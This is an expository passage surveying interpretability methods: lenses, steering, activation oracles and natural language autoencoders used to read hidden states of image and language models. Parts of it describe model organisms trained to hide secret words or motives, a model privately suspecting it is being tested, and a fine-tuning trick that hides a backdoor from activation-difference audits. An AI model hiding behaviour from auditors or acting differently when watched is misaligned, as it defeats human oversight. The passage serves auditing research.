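Kandinsky 2.2, another image generator, also has an image encoder. This encoder, CLIP ViT-bigG/14, is a vision transformer with 48 blocks of 16 attention heads each. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the Diffusion Lens to the encoder's residual stream and got pictures that began to resemble the input image around layer 30.

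The method worked much less well on the outputs of individual heads. A few heads in the last layers had outputs that decoded into recognizable content, such as a snake, but many decoded into similar pictures that had little to do with the input. This is probably because a head's output is only a small part of the sum that makes up the residual stream. By itself, it is unlike anything the generator was trained on, so the generator produces a generic image.

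Takatsuki and colleagues' solution, the Diffusion Steering Lens, keeps the rest of the sum and amplifies the head's part of it. They run the encoder once on the real image and once on random noise. If $x$ is the head's output on the image and $x^*$ its output on the noise, they return to the noise run and replace $x^*$ with

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

They also fix the output of every later head and MLP at its value from the noise run. Otherwise these components would respond to the amplified head, and the picture would mix the head's direct effect with its indirect effects. With the later components fixed, the change travels along the residual stream unaltered, and the final state is

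$$h_L^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$$

where $h_L^*$ is the final state of the noise run. The diffusion model then turns the encoder's output into a picture in 25 steps. The method is close to direct logit attribution, with a picture as the readout instead of a score.

Suppose the background $h_L^*$ has a length of 50 and the head's difference $x - x^*$ has a length of 2. Without amplification, the difference is 4% as long as the background, and the picture would mostly show the encoder's response to noise. At $\alpha = 100$, the amplified difference has a length of 200, four times that of the background. Because the final normalization discards the overall length, more amplification would hardly change the picture. This fits Takatsuki and colleagues' observation that low values of $\alpha$ gave noisy pictures while values above 10 gave stable ones.

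### Testing the pictures of heads

With the new method, more heads produced pictures that resembled the input, including some in earlier layers, such as layer 36. To check whether those heads matter, Takatsuki and colleagues ablated heads and measured how far the encoder's output moved for eight ImageNet photographs. Removing heads whose pictures looked more like the input tended to cause larger changes. This relationship was weaker for pictures from the plain Diffusion Lens.

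In a second test, the researchers pasted an unrelated object, such as a flower, onto each photograph. They used a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, to judge whether the main subject of each head's picture was clearly a flower. They then ablated the heads whose pictures met this test, working backward from the last layer, and checked whether the encoder's output moved toward its output for the photograph without the flower.

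They compared this with two other ways of choosing heads. One, repeated 50 times, picked the same number of heads per layer at random from those that got a "no". The other tried ablations and kept those that moved the output toward that of the clean photograph without disturbing the output too much, which should be close to the best possible choice. Ablating the heads chosen by their pictures did consistently better than the random choice and nearly as well as the near-optimal one. Results were similar for clocks, cars, fences and Santa Claus.

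This is better evidence than convincing pictures alone, because a diffusion model can generate a plausible scene from almost any vector. If the generator had added the flowers, removing those heads should not have removed the flower from the encoder's output. But the random baseline is a weak comparison because it excluded every head whose picture showed a flower. The test also used only eight photographs. Because it used large, obvious objects, it doesn't show that finer details in a picture, such as a texture or a background, come from the head. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder can introduce artifacts and that steering may change the content of the state.

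In the first test, some heads whose pictures closely resembled the input had little effect when ablated. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that later components made up for the loss, as McGrath and colleagues had found in language models. Another possible explanation is that these heads wrote very little. Because of the amplification, the pictures show the direction in which a head writes but little about how much it writes. Suppose two heads write in the same direction, with lengths of 2 and 20. After multiplication by 100, both are much longer than the background of 50, so their pictures will be almost identical even though one head contributes ten times as much as the other.

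### Steering features inside an image generator

One can also steer an image generator and use the image it produces as the readout. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered diffusion transformers, which are image generators built on the transformer architecture, using sparse autoencoder features. To label each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most, converted them into vectors with a model that maps images and text into a shared space, and averaged the vectors. A text query such as "red dress" then retrieves the feature whose average vector is most similar to the query's vector.

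To steer, they add the feature's direction to the hidden states inside a chosen region, such as the dress, at every denoising step:

$$h' = h + \rho\, R\, \hat{u}$$

The vector $\hat{u}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $R$ is the typical length of a hidden state at that step, and $\rho$ sets the relative strength. The prompt and the initial noise stay the same, so any change in the picture comes from the intervention.

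Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. They compared the features with a direction computed with access to the desired result. The best sets of features achieved up to 86% of that direction's improvement in match to the query. However, they used whichever strength scored highest in each case, so the results show the features at their best. The improvement should be smaller with a single strength chosen in advance.

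A feature's label describes what activates it, which isn't necessarily what it produces. A plain search for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses in general, and strengthening that feature does not make a dress red. When Xu and colleagues first subtracted the vector for "dress" from the query, the selected features changed the target more in all three generators they tested. Measured in thousandths of a similarity score, the average gain rose from 21.8 to 30.6 in SANA-Sprint, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 in Nitro-1-PixArt. The subtraction did not consistently reduce unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they selected features by the patches that activate them, whereas side effects depend on what the features' directions add to the model's activations.

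### Reading what fine-tuning added

In language models, steering gives its clearest readings when the vector is the difference between two models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a narrow set of data. If one runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts their hidden states, whatever they have in common cancels out:

$$\delta_j = h_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - h_j^{\mathrm{base}}$$

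Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computed this difference at the middle layer for each of the first five token positions and averaged it over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The average often revealed what the model had been fine-tuned on, even though the web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

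The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, reads each average activation difference in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to it to get a score for each token. Patchscopes inserts it into the model's activations on an unrelated prompt and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of it at every token position while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a method for baking cakes.

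The tests covered 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property. They came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
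- Six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word.
- One had acquired a preference for cats by training on nothing but sequences of numbers.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from patching were relevant to the fine-tuning data. This range is somewhat generous because it uses the best of the five positions and a grader with access to the training objective.

For a stricter test, Minder and colleagues gave the readouts to a GPT-5 agent that had to work out the training objective on its own. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents without readouts instead saw the fine-tuned model's normal answers to the same 20 questions used for steering. A second model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required only the broad topic, while a 4 required specific details.

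| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts of the difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Readouts of the difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readouts help, since an agent that had them but could ask no questions did far better than one that had no readouts but could ask 50. Even the best agent, though, usually identified only the general subject. The advantage also depended on the kind of model. Agents without readouts did very well on the word-guessing models, whose replies openly mention the game. For emergent misalignment, the readouts alone reliably revealed the bad training data or odd behavior in three of six cases. The 2026 paper *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* instead describes the differences in sentences. Its method recovered the secret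 word for most word-guessing models but did worse than the Activation Difference Lens on emergent misalignment.

### Why the traces are so strong

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its error by always representing "cakes", whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned state's component along $\delta$ with the original model's component and left the rest unchanged. For example, if $\delta$ points along the first coordinate, an original state of (0.2, 1) and a fine-tuned state of (0.9, 1.3) give (0.2, 1.3).

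In all three models tested, this made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse. Using differences between random hidden states in place of $\delta$ had much less effect, so the models do use the direction that the readout detects. On ordinary text, the replacement improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the direction is a harmful bias there. It made Gemma's predictions slightly worse, but random differences worsened them about as much.

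If narrow data is the cause, broader data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents about false facts and added ordinary web text. Even one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document, steered text resembled the fine-tuning data only slightly more than unsteered text did. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was considerably smaller in the other two models.

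The 91% success rate therefore applies to test models made in a particular way and is not an estimate for models in general. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. The traces of narrow training remained readable even when the researchers subtracted a model from before chat training, so that the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. Someone who wanted to hide a behavior could also go further than mixing by penalizing changes on ordinary text during fine-tuning, which largely hides a backdoor from this method, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

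Some of the information is available without reading hidden states. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of fine-tuning in the differences between the two models' output logits.

### How strength changes the reading

All of these methods multiply a vector by some number before decoding it, and the number can determine what the reader sees. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect for an idealized language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Their steering vector is the average state for contexts that express a concept minus the average for contexts that don't. In this model, adding $\alpha$ times the vector changes a token's probability from $p(z)$ to

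$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second.

Suppose the next token is "the" with probability 90%, "cake" with 9% and "frosting" with 1%, and that $M$ is 0, 1 and 2 for these tokens, respectively. The probabilities then depend on the steering strength as follows.

| Strength $\alpha$ | "the" | "cake" | "frosting" |
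|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

At low strength, steering barely changes the text. At moderate strength, the text is recognizably about cakes, and at high strength it repeats one word. The probability of "cake" rises and then falls as strength increases, although the word describes the concept well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising in probability. The peak also depends on the prompt, so a strength that works for one question may be too weak or too strong for another.

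They observed the same rise and fall in eleven real models. They also prove what happens in a real transformer at extreme strength. Each later layer normalizes its input, so the amount it adds stays limited while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Eventually everything else becomes negligible, and the logits approach

$$W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(v)$$

When the steering strength is too high, decoding the result amounts to applying the logit lens to the steering vector, and neither the prompt nor the later layers' computations matter. Steering normally has an advantage over a lens because the later layers can process the vector. Too much strength removes this advantage and gives the reading the same weaknesses as the logit lens. The words can still look convincing. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter", while those for "lying" included "thieves" but also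 "truth" and "spiritual".

Steering too strongly can also make a concept seem absent. At some strengths, the most likely token was a hyphen or a period, and the models produced broken text in which a judge found no sign of the concept. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes similar failures in Qwen3.5-27B, where strongly steered answers consisted of repeated markers or were almost empty. Such answers get a low misalignment score, as weakly steered answers do, but only because they have no meaningful content. Researchers therefore need to score coherence as well as the concept.

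In images, steering too strongly may instead alter parts of the picture outside the target. When Xu and colleagues doubled the strength for one "red dress" feature from 0.15 to 0.30, the dress matched the query no better, but the rest of the picture changed nearly twice as much. Someone who saw only the stronger version might conclude that the feature also represents something in the background.

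Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the steering strength at which the output breaks down or stops depending on the prompt, then choosing the strength below it that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss in prediction quality within a fixed limit. Some loss is unavoidable in their idealized model, where they prove that the prediction error grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. Minder and colleagues used a similar rule, searching for the highest strength at which a grader still judged the text coherent. Steering this strongly makes a trace easier to see, but the vividness of the steered text then doesn't show how strongly the fine-tuned model expresses the trait without steering.

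## Can a language model describe a hidden state in sentences?

Lenses return separate words, so they can show "Russian" and "user" but not that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker. A verbalizer is a language model that takes the hidden state as input, so it can express this in a sentence. But a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything, so researchers also have to test how much of the sentence comes from the hidden state.

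### Copying a state into another prompt

The simplest design needs no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on a source prompt and copies one of its hidden states. It then runs the model on a target prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the copied one, and lets the model continue. For example, the target prompt may list a few names, each with a short description, and end with the placeholder "x". The model then describes whatever the copied state represents.

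One test of this method used Vicuna 13B's hidden states at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". For the first two layers, the method produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 the description was of a title held by female sovereigns, and at layer 5 it was of the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. At layer 6 it was of Diana herself and mentioned her humanitarian work. The model apparently combines the words of the name step by step in early layers, where the logit lens shows little.

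The state from layer 6 must contain enough to identify Diana, because the target prompt doesn't mention her. It doesn't have to contain anything about humanitarian work, because the model could add that from its own knowledge during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their method shows what the model can produce from a state, which may include information the state doesn't store.

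In general, the researcher chooses a target model, a target prompt, a position $i^*$ in that prompt, a layer $\ell^*$, and a function $f$ that may transform the state on the way. The method then sets

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\left(h_i^\ell\right)$$

where $h_i^\ell$ is the source state and $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the state it replaces. The logit lens is the special case in which both runs use the same model, prompt and position, $f$ leaves the state unchanged, and the target layer is the last one. Only the normalization and the unembedding remain, so no later layer can add anything. The tuned lens is the same except that $f$ is a trained affine map.

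An earlier target layer leaves the model more layers in which to interpret the state, but also to add information to it. In the three-token example, the middle state (0.5, 2) unembeds to "France". If someone pasted it into a middle layer at the position of x in "The capital of x is", the model might well answer "Paris", even if the capital was never retrieved in the source run.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their method, Patchscopes, with linear probes on twelve tasks, such as naming a country's currency from the hidden state at the country's name. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six tasks and clearly worse on one. At naming the head of a company, it scored 48% and the probe 5%. But the comparison favors Patchscopes. The researchers counted it as correct if the answer appeared in the first 20 tokens it generated with any target layer, while the probe had one attempt.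 For half the tasks, there were also fewer than 40 examples to train and test the probe on.

The method can also repair some reasoning errors. Vicuna often failed on questions like "Who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script?", even when it could answer each half separately. Moving the state for the company to the place where it was needed to answer the second half raised accuracy from 20% to 50%. This suggests that the state represented Microsoft, or something close to it. But the test had only 46 questions, and the researchers again counted the best result over all pairs of layers.

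### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Patchscopes works only if the model happens to make sense of a pasted state. In 2024, Pan and colleagues instead trained a model to answer questions about hidden states, a task they called LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training so that the model, called an activation oracle, could answer questions unlike those it had trained on.

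The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt gives the number of the source layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation to the state at its placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own state at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation. If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 300, the formula adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of $v_i$. Activations from different layers therefore enter at a similar strength, but the formula discards their original lengths.

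The training set had about a million examples. Some came from Pan and colleagues' data, in which an assistant followed an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about that instruction from the activations. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage that produced the activations. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Including it improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

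Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could find hidden information in 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time. The best earlier method for reading a model's internals, based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. On a model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the margin was smaller, 59% to 52%.

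Another test used facts that models had learned by fine-tuning on biographies of 100 fictional people, such as each person's favorite food or sport. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a name. In the open models, it gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy without oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The open models could state over 80% of these facts when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of them. The open models did much worse on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that the activations may not represent the facts very robustly.

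An oracle usually answers even when it is guessing. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language*, looked for a way to tell guesses from better-founded answers. For free-text answers, the best method they found was to sample twenty answers and count how many agree. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data, supplied more layers and adjusted the injection formula. These changes made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

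*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an oracle can fail to name a concept that is still present in the activation. In the clearest case, oracles trained on a model with a secret word named that word 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An auditor who asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian has already suggested an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labeled answers. A verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language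 autoencoder, or NLA, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \left\| h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \right\|^2 \right]$$

where AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and every activation has a length of 1. To report the result, they use the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

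Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor consists of the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by an affine map, and it learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because derivatives don't pass through a choice of words. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

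Plain copies produced nonsense at first because they had never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both models on pairs of activations and guesses. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating guesses that Claude had made from the text, without access to any activations. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting from the warm start's style helped keep the descriptions readable.

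Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

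They also looked for signs that the model believed it was in a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions expressed this belief. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, they flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The rate generally fell when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they steered the model toward the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. The threshold of one description in 50 is arbitrary, so the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

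In another test, agents had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Some agents with an NLA found it without access to the model's training data.

### A describer that already knows the answer

Suppose a verbalizer receives the state at "United States" and correctly names the dollar as the currency. The state may contain "dollar", or it may contain only "United States" and the verbalizer, itself a language model, may supply the currency from its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

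They began with six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline was right 64% of the time on average. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. For Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, the LatentQA verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. The questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input.

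A verbalizer doesn't see the input text, but it may be able to recover it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text alone. When the text was reconstructed from the activations of all the tokens, Llama again averaged 64%. The verbalizer could therefore get its score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, though this doesn't prove that it does.

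For a cleaner test, they needed facts that the model under study had learned and the verbalizer hadn't. They introduced PersonaQA, a set of biographies that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. In one version, the people's names and their favorite things were all invented. The model under study learned these facts, but the LatentQA verbalizer and Patchscopes both scored zero on every attribute. Another version used real foods, sports and countries but shuffled them, so that a person's name no longer predicted their background. The verbalizer's answers on this version matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned, evidently because it relied on the names.

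Li and colleagues also reversed the test, giving the invented facts to the verbalizer and not to the model under study. A faithful verbalizer should then have scored zero. Instead, the LatentQA version averaged 27% over the six attributes, about the same as the 24% it averaged when both models had learned the facts. (Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for part of both scores.)

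The zero scores probably understate what verbalizers in general can do. Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled facts, and their oracle scored 14%, well above the 5% for a model without the training. A verbalizer that had never seen the secret words couldn't have named them from memory either. Wider training therefore seems to help an oracle read information it doesn't already have. But you still can't tell from a single correct answer whether it came from the activation or the oracle's memory.

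Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer a better reply to the objection from the input-only baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. The activations evidently contain clues that the model doesn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so the clues are in the text too. It's also possible that the activations contain only the clues and the verbalizer draws the conclusions.

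### What a good reconstruction score leaves open

A description with a high FVE can't be so general that it would fit any activation, but it can still be false. Someone at a party can point out a guest as "the man drinking gin" and be understood even though his glass holds water. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies an activation in this way.

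*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a monitoring model used NLA descriptions to choose between a true account of an activation and a rival account. The model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons when the rival described a different activation. When the rival was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the model chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

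The verbalizer could get a high score without a meaningful description by using a private code, such as signaling a topic by the order of its sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by shuffling the parts of each description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against a code in the content, such as mentioning a particular wrong king whenever the text is about Korean history, because that would survive translation. The objective doesn't discourage codes, and in early runs without a warm start the text sometimes degenerated while the FVE went up.

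The verbalizer could also repeat the input. NLA descriptions sometimes quote it, but they can't reproduce all of a long text because they have fewer than 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of their quantitative tests. Those tests are useful for tracking an NLA's progress, but they don't establish that it reveals anything that isn't in the text.

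The most serious problem in practice is confabulation, the invention of specific details. A forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that was started from deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal start, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were still wrong. Even with the normal start, training reduced the share of correct claims from 21% to 7.6%.

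Much of the explanation probably lies in the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token of the text. Claude quoted that token correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained with only this paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, almost as high as with the whole description. The other paragraphs, where a reader would look for the model's thoughts, therefore add very little to the score.

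Training does remove some kinds of irrelevant text. In another experiment from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, every warm-start description ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The statement couldn't help reconstruct any activation because it was the same for all of them, but a false claim can help if it varies with the text.

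*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Even so, a judge given only the description could classify the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time and pick its true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their NLAs for Claude.

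A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If the activation encodes an unstated suspicion that the model is being tested, a correct description of that suspicion would also count as unsupported. But many of the errors are clearly made up. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three other names in a single sentence.

Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the objective. For activations of length 1, the lowest expected loss that any reconstructor can achieve from a description $z$ is

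$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "right or up" leaves two possibilities whose average is (0.5, 0.5), so the loss is 0.59. The description "right or left" also leaves two possibilities, but their average is zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no description at all. Both are equally informative, but training rewards only the first.

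Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the description "right or left" is now enough to rule out up, so it earns a reward. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while unsupported claims increased less, though it still doesn't verify the claims.

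### The developers' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. All of these results concern claims that can be checked against the text, and there is no comparable record for checking claims about what the model believed.

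They used steering to check claims about the model's internal reasoning. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's state produced a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

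A second experiment isn't open to the objection that the edit just promotes the word "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't name a specific number.

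Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the steering vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would to a prompt with the same content. The experiment would then show that the state affects the answer, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. Similarly, they argue that the changes used to test for evaluation awareness would also affect a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks. They also object to the announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", because readers may mistake a description for testimony.

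Better training reduces some of the errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for correct claims and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 steps, which made checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they applied both throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that all their measures improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

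### Sentences compared with a single matrix

A lens takes far less compute than a method that describes hidden states in sentences. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the Jacobian lens needs one matrix of about 17 million numbers per layer, and each readout takes one multiplication by that matrix before the unembedding. Training an activation oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and every answer requires running a full language model. An NLA needs two models, and for Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone used 16 GPUs for a day and a half.

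Each description has around 500 tokens, so describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, so an auditor has to choose where to look. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of neighboring tokens and described the average. This worked well for detecting that a model had fabricated a result, because the signal was present throughout the fabricated passage. But it worked badly for secret words, which appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply and became diluted in wider windows.

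A verbalizer can express relations that a list of words leaves open. For example, "even", "reward" and "penalty" could all appear near the top of a lens readout without showing whether even numbers go with the reward or the penalty. A verbalizer may also be able to use information stored nonlinearly in the hidden state, which a linear map would miss. But the same layers also let it look up facts and fill in plausible details. A lens has much less capacity to do that. It also scores every token in the vocabulary, so an analyst can check where a particular word ranks even if it is far from the top, whereas a description gives no score for a concept it doesn't mention.

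## When does a readout misrepresent what the later layers compute?

A lens is less able than a verbalizer to introduce made-up content, but the words it returns can still mislead people about what a model is doing. Often they discover this only by intervening on the hidden state or checking what the lens would return without it.

### Do early layers guess common words?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues gave four language models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and used the tuned lens to read a next-token prediction at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. Those ten tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and around 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. The researchers conclude that the model starts with a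 statistical guess, because it has little context yet, and refines it later.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost only by adding a constant vector to every state.

A constant of this kind can produce the pattern that Gupta and colleagues found. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "zebra" and "quartz". One prompt's early state gives them logits of 0, 1 and 0, and another's gives 0, 0 and 1. The logit lens ranks "zebra" first for the first prompt and "quartz" first for the second, each with a probability of 58%. If the constant adds 3 to the logit of "the", the tuned lens ranks "the" first for both prompts with a probability of 84%, although both states gave it a logit of 0.

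Gupta and colleagues saw a contrast like this in their own models. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead of common ones. They attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early states, which is probably right. But if the two lenses differ in the early layers by little more than a constant, the common words come from that constant. It represents the average of what the remaining layers will add, so the "guess" would come from layers that haven't run yet.

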